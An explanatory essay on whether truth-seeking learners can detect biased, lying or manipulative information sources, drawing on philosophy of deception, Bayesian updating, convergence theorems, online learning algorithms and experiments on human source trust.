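# Can truth-seeking learners detect deception by biased or adversarial information sources?

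## What is a misleading source, and why expect a learner to notice one?

A misleading source is a person, publication or device whose reports leave the people who rely on it further from the truth than they had to be. Some sources mislead through carelessness, some are partisan, and some lie for gain. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have asked whether a learner who wants the truth and tracks her sources' records will come to recognise the misleading ones. A common answer is that she will, given time, but this answer depends on conditions that people seldom state.

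Suppose Ruth has migraines and follows medical news through five outlets. Four employ ordinary reporters, who are competent but fallible. A drug manufacturer pays the fifth, but Ruth doesn't know this. The manufacturer releases a migraine drug, and all five outlets write about it.

### Reports and Bayes' rule

The *state* is whether the drug works, which is what Ruth wants to know. Each outlet is a *source*, and what it prints about the drug is its *report*. An outlet's *reporting rule* is how its reports depend on what it knows, including what it leaves out. Ruth never sees this rule, so she has to work back from the articles.

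Suppose that an ordinary outlet writes favourably about 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of the drugs that do not, so that its *accuracy*, the probability that its report matches the state, is 80%. The fifth outlet writes favourably about every one of the manufacturer's drugs that works and about half of those that fail. The same warm article is then worth less from the fifth outlet than from the others, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Ruth's *prior* is her probability before she reads the article, and her *posterior* is her probability afterwards. In odds form the rule reads:

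posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If one in three new migraine drugs works, Ruth's prior odds are 1 to 2. Praise from an ordinary outlet has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 2 and her probability to two thirds. Praise from the fifth outlet has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 2, a probability of one half. If Ruth mistakes the fifth outlet for an ordinary one, her probability will be two thirds when it should be one half.

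Doctors read diagnostic tests in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. An outlet can be treated as a test for whether drugs work, with a high false positive rate if the outlet is corrupt.

The literal wording of a report does not affect this calculation. An outlet that condemned every good drug and praised every bad one would be perfectly informative to a reader who knew its habit. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves a version of this for games of cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. If the messages in an equilibrium are swapped around and the listener reinterprets them to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcomes. Ruth therefore needs to know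 the rule a source follows in choosing its reports, and whether its sentences are true is only part of that.

### Error, bias, lying and deception

A reporter who misreads a table and overstates the drug's effect has made an *error*. If an outlet's errors lean in one direction, the outlet is *biased*, even if nobody there intends it. An editor who finds new treatments exciting and failed ones dull will slant the coverage without noticing. A *strategic* source chooses its reports for their effect on what the audience believes or does. This is not always hostile. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) mentions parents who exaggerate the dangers of drinking to children who would otherwise underestimate them, which may leave the children with roughly the right belief. A *manipulator*, such as the fifth outlet, is a strategic source whose aims conflict with the learner's aim of believing the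 truth.

Lying is narrower than any of this. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, or at least not to believe it is true. The statement itself need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation lies by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there, so the guards end up with a true belief.

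Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up with a false belief. If a child with homework says she has none and nobody believes her, she has lied but deceived no one. Most philosophers also require that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief, and use "mislead" more broadly to include doing so by accident. In this usage, a biased outlet can mislead a reader without deceiving her if it doesn't intend her to believe something false.

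So a lie need not deceive. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) give the example of Alice, who tells Bob that it is midnight while they stand outdoors at midday. Inflated letters of recommendation are a more practical example, since employers know the custom and discount the praise. If the fifth outlet called all the manufacturer's products breakthroughs, and every reader knew this, the word would have a likelihood ratio of one and would not change anyone's beliefs. Lies turn directly into false beliefs only when the listener is what Sobel calls credulous, meaning that she takes each message at its accepted meaning.

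A source can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Schauer and Zeckhauser call such a statement a *palter*. The fifth outlet palters if it correctly reports that patients on the new drug had a third fewer attacks but omits that patients on a dummy pill improved just as much. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies, because they are harder to identify and punish and therefore more tempting. They give no count to support this, but their reasoning about incentives is plausible.

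The outlet could also print nothing about a trial that went badly. Ruth then receives *filtered evidence*, true evidence selected by someone who decides what she sees. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping a person ignorant, without giving her a false belief, counts as deceiving her. If someone hides the newspaper page that reports an earthquake, the reader is uninformed, but it is hard to call her mistaken about anything. Ruth, however, would have a false belief if she took the outlet's silence to mean that there was no bad news.

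Ruth deals in probabilities and is rarely certain of anything, so a definition of deception that applies to her needs something other than "false belief". Sobel compares the belief a message induces with the beliefs other available messages would have induced. When there are only two possible states, his definition counts a message as deceptive if another available message would have led the listener to assign a higher probability to the truth. Eilat and Neeman compare the induced belief with the one the source's expected conduct would have induced, so deception means departing from the rule the listener expects the source to follow.

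These definitions disagree about sources whose habits everyone knows. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted and predators send the signal as readily as mates do, it is evidence for neither, and it becomes unclear whether the predator is still deceiving anyone. Suppose that Ruth knows the fifth outlet's rule exactly, and the outlet praises a drug that fails. By Sobel's measure it has deceived her, because a critical article would have told her the truth. By Eilat and Neeman's it has not, because it did what she expected. The disagreement is partly substantive, since Sobel's measure detects when a listener is wrong about the state, and Eilat and Neeman's when she is wrong about the source.

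### Being right, knowing the rule, knowing the motive

"Seeing through" a source can mean three things. Ruth might avoid being misled about the drug, know the outlet's reporting rule, or know its motive, and she can do any of these without the others.

If the drug works and all five outlets say so, she comes to believe the truth without knowing that one of them takes money for its coverage. Sartre's guards were in the same position, since they were right about where the comrade was but didn't know the prisoner had meant to mislead them.

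Or she may have kept a tally for years, and know to the percentage point how often the fifth outlet praises drugs that fail. She still can't tell from the tally why it does, because money, an enthusiastic editor or a habit of copying press releases would all produce the same figures. She can also still be misled about a particular drug. When the drug fails and the outlet praises it, her probability that the drug works rises from a third to a half, which is correct by Bayes' rule but further from the truth.

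Finally, Ruth may read a line at the foot of the page that discloses who pays for it. She then knows the motive, but not how the money affects what the page says. The page might praise everything, leave out side effects, or be unaffected. In an old joke, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, he is right that Pavel means to deceive him but wrong about how, and a true statement has misled him. Ruth makes the same mistake if she rejects an accurate article because of who paid for it.

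Even a receiver who knows both a source's rule and its motive may not learn the true state. The fifth outlet's figures come from an example in Eilat and Neeman, who build on earlier work by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The sender wants the receiver to act whatever the state is, but the receiver wants to act only if the state is favourable, and does so once the probability of that reaches one half. Both know all of this. If the sender is not bound by a rule, it will always send the favourable message, and the receiver will ignore it. If it is bound to send that message every time the state is favourable and half the time when it is not, the message raises the probability to exactly one half, and the receiver acts. Ruth would then buy the drug in two thirds of cases, although it works in one third.

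If she had ignored the outlet and never bought, she would have been wrong whenever the drug worked, which is one time in three. By following the outlet, she is wrong whenever the drug fails and the outlet praises it anyway, which is also one time in three. Knowing the rule kept her from doing worse on average than she would have done alone, but it did not protect her in every case. Sobel argues similarly that in cheap talk a rational receiver is not fooled on average, but that in some states the sender leads him to a worse decision, which he can prevent only by not listening.

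The hope that learners will detect misleading sources is therefore most defensible if it means that they will learn each source's reporting rule. Ruth should learn how much weight to give each outlet's reports, which on average will improve her beliefs about drugs. She doesn't need to know an outlet's motive while its rule stays the same, but knowing the motive helps when she has to guess whether the rule will change.

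### The argument for detection

Put as an argument, the hope has five premises.

1. The learner's prior rules out neither the truth about the state nor the source's actual reporting rule.
2. Rival hypotheses about the state and the sources predict different observations.
3. Some evidence reaches the learner that the sources do not control.
4. A source's past conduct bears on its future conduct.
5. The harm that the source does before the learner detects it is bearable.

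The conclusion is that a learner who keeps gathering evidence and updating on it will find out which sources mislead her, and by how much, in time to use that knowledge.

The argument again uses Bayes' rule, this time to learn about the source itself. Suppose Ruth gives the fifth outlet a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of following the slanted rule. Her probability that a source is of the trustworthy kind is its *reputation*, here 90%. The outlet praises a drug, and a regulator later finds that the drug does nothing. An ordinary outlet praises a failed drug 20% of the time and a slanted one 50% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favour of slant. The odds of slant go from 1 to 9 to 2.5 to 9, and the reputation falls to 78%. After three such findings, and none in the outlet's favour, it is about 37%. Proofs show that this kind of learning converges on the truth under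 suitable conditions, and *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) describes a tradition, going back to C. S. Peirce, that judges methods of inference by whether they converge.

The first premise is needed because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as striking out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest, and scaling cannot raise a probability of zero. If Ruth is certain that outlets with a medical advisory board do not take money for coverage, she will see the regulator's findings as a run of bad luck. The premise has to cover the outlet's reporting rule as well as the state. A reader who considers only "honest" and "praises everything" will move towards one of them even if the outlet does something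 else, such as reporting honestly on everything except the manufacturer's best-selling product.

The second premise, *identification*, requires that the competing hypotheses predict different evidence. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, so it does not change their relative odds. Ruth would expect five favourable articles if the drug worked and the outlets were honest, but she would expect the same articles if the drug failed and the manufacturer was paying all five outlets. Rereading them, or reading a thousand more of the same sort, will not help her tell which hypothesis is true. If she initially thought the innocent explanation twenty times as probable as the other, she will still think so.

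The third premise says that the learner gets some *feedback*, meaning evidence about the state that doesn't reach her through the sources she is judging. For Ruth, this might be the regulator's decision or her own headaches. The second premise doesn't guarantee feedback, because hypotheses can differ in what they predict about a regulator's findings even if Ruth never sees those findings, or sees them only as the five outlets choose to report them. A manipulator that also controlled the evidence used to check its reports could make that evidence agree with them.

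The fourth premise is needed because past articles help Ruth only if they are evidence about the next one. Logic alone does not make them evidence. The entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of a hundred ravens, all black. Whether they should raise one's probability that the next raven is black depends on the prior, and under some coherent priors they should lower it. Similarly, a hundred accurate articles support trust in the next one only for a reader who already thinks that outlets tend to continue as they have started, and her trust is well placed only if this outlet does.

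The last premise concerns the harm a learner suffers while gathering evidence. Ruth grew more suspicious each time a drug the outlet praised did not work, and if she was taking these drugs herself, each observation meant months of untreated migraine. At the figures above, she needs three such observations before she thinks slant more likely than not. That may be tolerable with migraine pills, but a drug that can destroy the liver may kill her before she can make a second observation, and then a guarantee of finding out eventually is no use to her.

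## How does a learner find out whom to trust when it can check the answers?

People are bad at recognising lies when they hear them, so a learner has reason to keep records of her sources instead of judging each statement by itself. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges met each speaker only briefly and had no training or equipment. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

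Judges labeled 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths as lies, so a verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds that the speaker is lying by roughly 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, the probability that a statement is a lie rises from 10% to about 12% when a judge calls it one. Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect is still slightly larger than most in social psychology, so people do pick up some difference between lies and truths, but their hunches are a weak basis for deciding whom to believe.

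According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo also found that experienced judges did no better than novices at detecting lies, and that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than luck alone would produce. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old, judge people's honesty in twelve studies. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on truths and lies about people's feelings towards their friends.

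Psychologists disagree about why people believe more than they doubt. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people passively presume honesty until something triggers suspicion, because easy communication matters more to them than catching lies on the spot. Street's adaptive lie detector account holds that people weigh the evidence they have by how informative they think it is. A speaker's face and voice reveal little, so people rely on what is usual in the situation, which is mostly honesty. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, conclude that the theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Both predict that a listener who can judge only the speaker's manner will miss many lies.

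People who catch a lie often have outside evidence, such as a confession or facts they already knew. Ruth had such evidence when the regulator found that a drug her fifth outlet had praised did nothing. That one finding multiplied the odds of slant by 2.5, far more than a hunch about the article's tone would have.

### Learning about the drug and the outlet together

An article about a drug is evidence about both the drug and the outlet that published it. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) give a simple model of this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is a randomiser, which makes a positive report with some fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. The learner does not know which kind of source she has, and her prior treats the source's reliability and the truth of the claim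 as independent.

Suppose an unfamiliar outlet reports that a single dose of a new drug cures migraine for life. Ruth gives this claim a probability of 10%. She thinks the outlet is as likely to be reliable as not, and that an unreliable outlet would print such a story half the time. There are two ways she could have come to read it:

- The outlet is reliable and the claim is true. This has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
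- The outlet is unreliable and happened to print the story. This has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the claim is true in a tenth of these cases.

The probability that the outlet would report this story was therefore 0.30. Because the claim was so unlikely, Ruth's probability that the outlet is reliable falls from 50% to 0.05/0.30, or 17%. Her probability that the claim is true still rises, from 10% to 25%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources and found support for this model.

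If a source gets known answers right, its later reports are stronger evidence. Bovens and Hartmann call this kind of check calibration, and give the example of archaeologists testing a dating technique on ancient objects with dates carved into them before relying on it for others. If Ruth finds two old stories in which the outlet reported correctly on drugs she knows work, the odds that it is reliable rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The story about the lifelong cure would then raise her probability that its claim is true from 10% to 50%, compared with 25% without the checks.

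Checks help only if a bad source could fail them. If an unreliable outlet would praise 90% of all drugs, whether or not they work, two correct stories about drugs that work raise the probability that an outlet is reliable only from 50% to 55%. Correctly dismissing one useless drug would raise it from 50% to 91%. If Ruth suspects an outlet of praising too many drugs, she therefore learns most by looking up what it said about drugs that failed.

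*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) distinguishes this method, which relies on known outcomes, from judging a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes. Pregnancy tests, for example, can be judged by known outcomes because everyone eventually finds out whether the result was right. A learner who can't check anything can use only the second method, which has problems of its own.

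### A liar's reports are informative

In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth, so the model cannot represent a source that is usually wrong. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by Erik Olsson in which a source's accuracy can range from always right to always wrong.

Suppose a source answers questions that each have two possible answers, A and B. The source may be honest (right 90% of the time), random (right 50% of the time) or lying (right 10% of the time), and the learner's priors for these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Before any checks, she should expect the source to be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. If she thinks A and B are equally likely and the source says "A", her probability of A should rise to 0.70, just as it would if she knew the source was 70% accurate.

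People do not quite follow this rule. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, people reacted less than they should have to a source of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news was good. Stock prices showed the same pattern in response to analysts with no record of past forecasts.

The learner now checks ten of the source's answers and finds that only two were right.

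| Kind of source | Prior | Probability of two right in ten | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 | below 0.00001 |
| Random | 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.0132 | 0.40 |
| Lying | 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.0194 | 0.60 |

The learner initially thought the source was most likely honest, but now considers that practically impossible. She is less sure whether it lies or guesses, and gives these probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40, because a guesser gets two or fewer answers right about one time in eighteen and she initially thought guessing three times as likely as lying. The source then says "A" on a new question. A liar gives the true answer with probability 0.1 and a guesser with probability 0.5, so the probability of this report is about 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.26 if A is true, and about 0.74 if B is true. If she gave A a probability of 0.5 before the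 report, she now lowers it to about 0.26.

If she were certain that the source was lying, its "A" would lower her belief to 0.10, just as an honest source's "B" would. A source that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the learner knows which it is. A random source is useless because its reports have a likelihood ratio of one. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) shows that such reports drop out of the formula for the posterior, however many there are.

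Reversing a liar's claims works this well only when there are two possible answers. Suppose that exactly one of six treatments works, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that a liar names a wrong treatment 90% of the time, choosing at random among the five. When the liar names a treatment, the probability that it works falls from 17% to 10%, and the probability for each of the others rises to 18%. An honest source that was right 90% of the time would raise the probability of the treatment it named to 90%. The method also depends on the liar not noticing that its audience is reversing its claims.

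### When the learner must converge on the truth

After ten checks, the learner was fairly sure that the source was not honest, but undecided about whether it was lying or guessing. Several theorems describe what happens if she keeps checking.

Leonard Savage proved one of the simplest convergence results in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and gives each a positive prior. Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and no two hypotheses give the same distribution. As observations accumulate, the learner's probability for the true hypothesis almost certainly approaches one.

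The proof uses logarithms. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio at each observation, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that hypothesis P is true and Q is its rival. The average amount that each observation adds in favour of P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if P and Q predict exactly the same observations, and otherwise positive. By the law of large numbers, the total after n observations is close to n times the average, so the odds in favour of the truth grow roughly like e raised to the power nD.

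D therefore determines how fast the learner learns. If the source in the example is lying, D between lying and guessing is 0.37 per check, so each check multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The learner needs about eleven more checks to reach odds of 99 to 1. For Ruth's fifth outlet, which praises every drug that works and half of those that fail, D against an ordinary outlet is 0.22 for each drug she can check. Starting from a 10% suspicion of slant, she would typically need to check about thirty drugs to become 99% sure.

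A subtler manipulator would take much longer to catch. Suppose the fifth outlet treated working drugs like an ordinary outlet but praised 25% of failed drugs, where an ordinary outlet praises 20%. D would be only 0.007 per failed drug, and Ruth would need about 920 of them to become equally sure. Savage's theorem still applies, but she is unlikely to see that many failed drugs in her lifetime. A source that distorts less does less harm per report, but it can continue for longer before it is caught.

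Savage's finite list is restrictive because a source's accuracy could be any number between 0 and 1. Joseph Doob removed this restriction in 1949, while still assuming that draws are independent and that different values of the unknown quantity give different probabilities for the observations. The posterior then concentrates on the true value, except possibly for a set of values that has probability zero under the learner's prior.

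That exception can be large, because what it contains depends on the learner's own prior. If she is certain that no source is worse than random, and the source is right 10% of the time, her estimate of its accuracy will settle on 50%. She will then ignore the source, although she could have been right 90% of the time by reversing its reports.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the assumption of independent draws in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). They considered two people who see the same observations and may assign different probabilities, but agree on which events have probability zero. As the observations accumulate, the two people's predictions about the whole future sequence almost certainly converge. If we replace one person's probabilities with the true chances, it follows that the other's predictions almost certainly approach the true chances, provided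 that everything she rules out really has no chance of happening. She meets this condition if she initially gave positive probability to the process that generates the observations. The result holds even if a source changes its conduct over time, as long as her prior allowed for the way it changes.

Blackwell and Dubins' result is stronger than what Savage and Doob prove in that it allows observations to depend on one another. But it is weaker in that it is only about predictions, so Ruth could come to predict the fifth outlet's articles perfectly and still not know its motive.

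### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the sources

The convergence theorems hold only if Ruth's prior covers the truth, and it may not. Computer scientists have found a different sort of guarantee, which holds however the sources behave. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed the weighted majority algorithm around 1990, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire generalised it in 1997 as Hedge.

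Each round, every source gives advice. The learner later finds out each source's *loss*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad its advice turned out to be. If the advice can only be right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1. Hedge works as follows.

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Pick a source at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow its advice.
3. When the answer arrives, find the loss of every source, including those not followed.
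4. Multiply each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number chosen in advance, and go back to step 2.

The weighted majority algorithm replaces the random choice with a weighted vote, and each source that is wrong loses a fixed fraction of its weight. If that fraction is a half, the learner makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where N is the number of sources and m is the number of mistakes the best one makes. With 100 sources, one of which is never wrong, the learner makes at most 16 mistakes. However, an adversary who can predict the vote can make it wrong every time, which is why Hedge picks at random.

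Hedge's guarantee concerns *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the source that did best over the whole period. After T rounds with N sources, and with η set to √(8 ln N / T), her expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

This follows from the total weight of all the sources, which is always at least the weight of the best source, e^(−ηL), where L is that source's total loss. In every round in which the learner's expected loss is large, the sources with most of the weight are doing badly, so the total weight shrinks by a large factor. The learner's total expected loss therefore can't be much greater than L, or the total weight would fall below the best source's weight. The exact calculation gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the stated value of η minimizes this bound.

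With 100 sources and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × 4.605 / 2), or about 152 units of loss, which is about 0.015 per round. It holds even if all the sources conspire and know the algorithm and the current weights, as long as they can't predict the learner's next random choice. The average regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

Hedge is closely related to Bayes' rule. If each source assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, then with η equal to 1 Hedge updates the weights exactly as Bayes' rule would. The bound above does not cover these losses because they can exceed 1.

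The guarantee limits only how much worse the learner does than the best source, and that source may itself be bad. If the manufacturer has bribed all 100 sources and the best of them is wrong 5,000 times, the learner can expect to make up to 5,152 mistakes, and would do as well by tossing a coin.

Hedge does not identify deceivers either. It lowers the weight of a liar and of an incompetent source in the same way, and does not record why either was wrong. A source that is accurate on every question but one will keep a high weight, even if it chose that question carefully. Hedge will also discard a consistent liar, although the opposite of the liar's advice might be the best advice available. The learner can fix this by adding an imaginary source for each real one that always says the opposite. This increases the list to 200 sources but raises the bound only from 152 to 163.

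Finally, the loss in any single round is at most 1. If most rounds concern headache pills and one concerns a drug that destroys the liver, the learner has to scale the losses so that a destroyed liver counts as 1 and a headache as a tiny fraction. A regret of 152 would then allow for many destroyed livers.

### How well people learn which sources mislead

Bayesian learning and Hedge both require the learner to keep an accurate record of how reliable each source has been. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this. Participants imagined living on a planet where a blue and a green policy were equally likely to be the better one in each round. A news station showed them how many of its five experts endorsed each policy. Participants then stated how confident they were about which was better, with a reward for getting it right. Each participant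 saw four stations in turn, for 28 learning rounds each. They knew that stations might be biased or uninformative, but not what the four types were.

| Station | Chance that an expert endorses blue if blue is better | Chance that an expert endorses blue if green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Lying | 25% | 75% |
| Slanted | 90% | 50% |

In one version, 123 American adults learned the right answer after every round. They learned to follow the helpful station and give less weight to the random one, and on average they reversed the lying station's reports. Their accuracy with the lying station was no better than chance at first, but by the end it was almost as high as with the helpful station. They said they trusted the lying station least of the four, but they rated it higher for improving their decisions than for trustworthiness, so some of them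 evidently understood that they could use a source they did not trust.

In the other version, 111 different people got noisy feedback from a second panel of five experts, each right 75% of the time, so they never learned the answer for certain. During the first half of the rounds with the lying station, their accuracy was below chance because they believed it. In the second half, their accuracy rose to chance because they had mostly learned to ignore it. In a short test afterwards, they reversed its reports, but only weakly.

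Part of the reason is that participants started out trusting. By fitting a model to their answers, Schulz and colleagues estimated that participants initially expected experts to be right 60% of the time in the version with full feedback and 68% in the noisy version. Participants were not unusually slow to lower this expectation, at least with full feedback, where the researchers could measure it. Starting with trust was a handicap with these stations, but it would be sensible if most sources were honest.

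Participants in both versions also continued to give the random station a little weight. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, found something similar even when people knew a source's accuracy from the start. In their main study, 204 people chose repeatedly between slot machines, and computerised agents told them whether they had won. One agent told the truth only half the time, so its reports were worthless, but they still affected people's choices. The instructions did not point out that being right half the time is the same as guessing, so some participants may not have realised it.

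The slanted station was the hardest to learn about. If three of its five experts endorse blue, someone who knows the station's rule should give blue a probability of 19%, because such weak support from a station that favours blue is evidence against blue. The same count from the helpful station should lead to a probability of 75%. With full feedback, participants who saw three endorsements from the slanted station were almost undecided on average, so they had corrected for some of the slant. But most individuals showed no clear correction. With noisy feedback, participants showed no detectable correction even on average.

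Schulz and colleagues explain that a learner must track two numbers for the slanted station, but only one for each of the others. The two numbers are how often the experts endorse blue when blue is better and how often they endorse it when green is better. With full feedback, she learns about only one of these each round, so she has about 14 rounds for each. With noisy feedback, she often can't be sure which one she is learning about. Based on the experiment's figures, the majority of the second panel would endorse the wrong policy about one time in ten.

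The slant also reduced participants' accuracy too little for them to notice it. Given the probabilities in the design, a participant who followed the majority of the slanted station's experts would be right about 75% of the time, although she would be wrong in half of the rounds in which green was better. One who knew about the slant, and chose blue only when four or five experts endorsed it, would be right about 87% of the time.

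Schulz and colleagues also ran an ideal Bayesian learner through both versions. It did almost as well with noisy feedback as with full feedback, and reached high accuracy about halfway through. The noisy evidence therefore contained most of what participants needed to judge the stations, but they could not make full use of it in 28 rounds.

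## What if the learner can never check the answers?

Suppose medical writers have split into two camps that contradict each other about every new drug. Ruth knows that one camp is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, but she doesn't know which is which. Half of all new drugs work. She takes none of them and never hears whether any of them worked.

If camp 1 is the good one, it praises 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that fail, which comes to half of all drugs. If it is the bad one, it praises 10% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that fail, which also comes to half. Camp 2 praises the other half in either case. Ruth should expect the same articles under both hypotheses, so any sequence of them has a likelihood ratio of one. After reading a thousand, she will trust camp 1 exactly as much as she did at the start.

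This would change if she could look up even one drug. When a drug that camp 1 praised turns out to work, the odds that camp 1 is the good one rise to 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, and a second such finding raises them to 81 to 1. If the camps made their mistakes independently, instead of always contradicting each other, a single checked disagreement would bring the odds to 81 to 1. The probability that camp 1 is right and camp 2 is wrong would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if camp 1 is the good one, but 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if camp 2 is.

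### Identification

If Ruth can never check the answers, the rival hypotheses predict the same observations. Identification therefore fails, and D, which sets the speed of learning, is zero. Ruth needs a different kind of observation, for which the hypotheses make different predictions.

Sometimes a little background knowledge is enough to tell the camps apart. If Ruth knows that only a third of new drugs work, then out of 30 drugs she can expect the good camp to praise about 11 (nine that work and two that fail) and the bad camp about 19 (one that works and 18 that fail). By counting the drugs each camp praises, she would typically need about 32 articles to reach odds of 99 to 1. But a manipulator who knew she was counting could praise one of the ten drugs that work and ten of the 20 that fail. That also makes 11, so counting would no longer help her tell the camps apart.

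When the data cannot show what is true, people who start with different opinions can keep them. Suppose Ruth gives camp 1 a 70% chance of being the good one and her brother Simon gives it 30%. As before, half of all drugs work. Whenever camp 1 praises a drug, Ruth's probability that it works should be 66% and Simon's 34%. Even if they both read the same articles and follow Bayes' rule, they will still disagree by the same amount in twenty years.

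### Two readers who each expect to learn the truth

Ruth and Simon disagreed from the start about whom to trust. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a much smaller difference can be enough. The paper's basic example has two possible states and a long sequence of public signals, each with two possible values. Suppose the state is whether a drug works, and the signals are patients' forum posts, each favourable or unfavourable. Ruth and Simon read them all.

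In the standard version of the model, both readers are certain how to interpret the posts. For example, they may be sure that 75% of posts will be favourable if the drug works and 25% if it fails. As posts accumulate, the share of favourable ones settles at one of these figures, and both readers learn whether the drug works.

This certainty leads the readers to an extreme conclusion even if the share settles somewhere neither hypothesis predicts. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 posts are favourable. The readers expected about 750 or about 250, give or take 14, so this result is extremely unlikely under either hypothesis. But 600 is closer to 750, and Bayes' rule gives odds of 3^200 to 1, or about 10^95 to 1, that the drug works. Neither reader considers that they may have misunderstood the forum, though Acemoglu and colleagues think sensible people would. Similarly, radioactive residue at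 three sites in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but inspectors who find it everywhere should suspect their instruments.

The three economists therefore assume *full support*, which means that each reader gives at least a little probability to every possible share of favourable posts, whichever state is true. The manufacturer might be paying for posts, or perhaps only disappointed patients bother to write. After enough posts Ruth knows the long-run share, ρ, and her odds that the drug works are

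posterior odds = prior odds × f_works(ρ) / f_fails(ρ)

Here f_works(ρ) is the probability density Ruth assigned in advance to the share ρ if the drug works, and f_fails(ρ) is the density she assigned if it fails. Neither density is zero, so the ratio is finite and she never becomes certain. Further posts can't help, because she could learn only ρ from them, and she already knows it. With full support, any share of favourable posts could come from either state, so the share no longer identifies whether the drug works.

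Suppose the doubt is small. Ruth is 99% sure that she understands the forum, so she puts 99% probability on a share within half a percentage point of 76% if the drug works, and within half a point of 24% if it fails. In both cases, she spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all possible shares. Simon's beliefs are the same, except that his figures are 74% and 26%. Ruth starts with a probability of one third that the drug works, and Simon with two thirds.

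| Long-run share of favourable posts | Ruth's final probability that the drug works | Simon's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | above 99.9% | 67% |
| 74% | 33% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 26% | 33% | below 0.1% |
| 24% | below 0.1% | 67% |

At 76% the density ratio for Ruth is about 9,900, so she is practically certain that the drug works. For Simon, 76% is outside both ranges he expected, so he concludes that the posts are uninformative and returns to his prior. Before reading anything, Ruth is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and equally sure that Simon won't, while Simon expects the opposite. Whatever happens, their final probabilities differ by at least a third.

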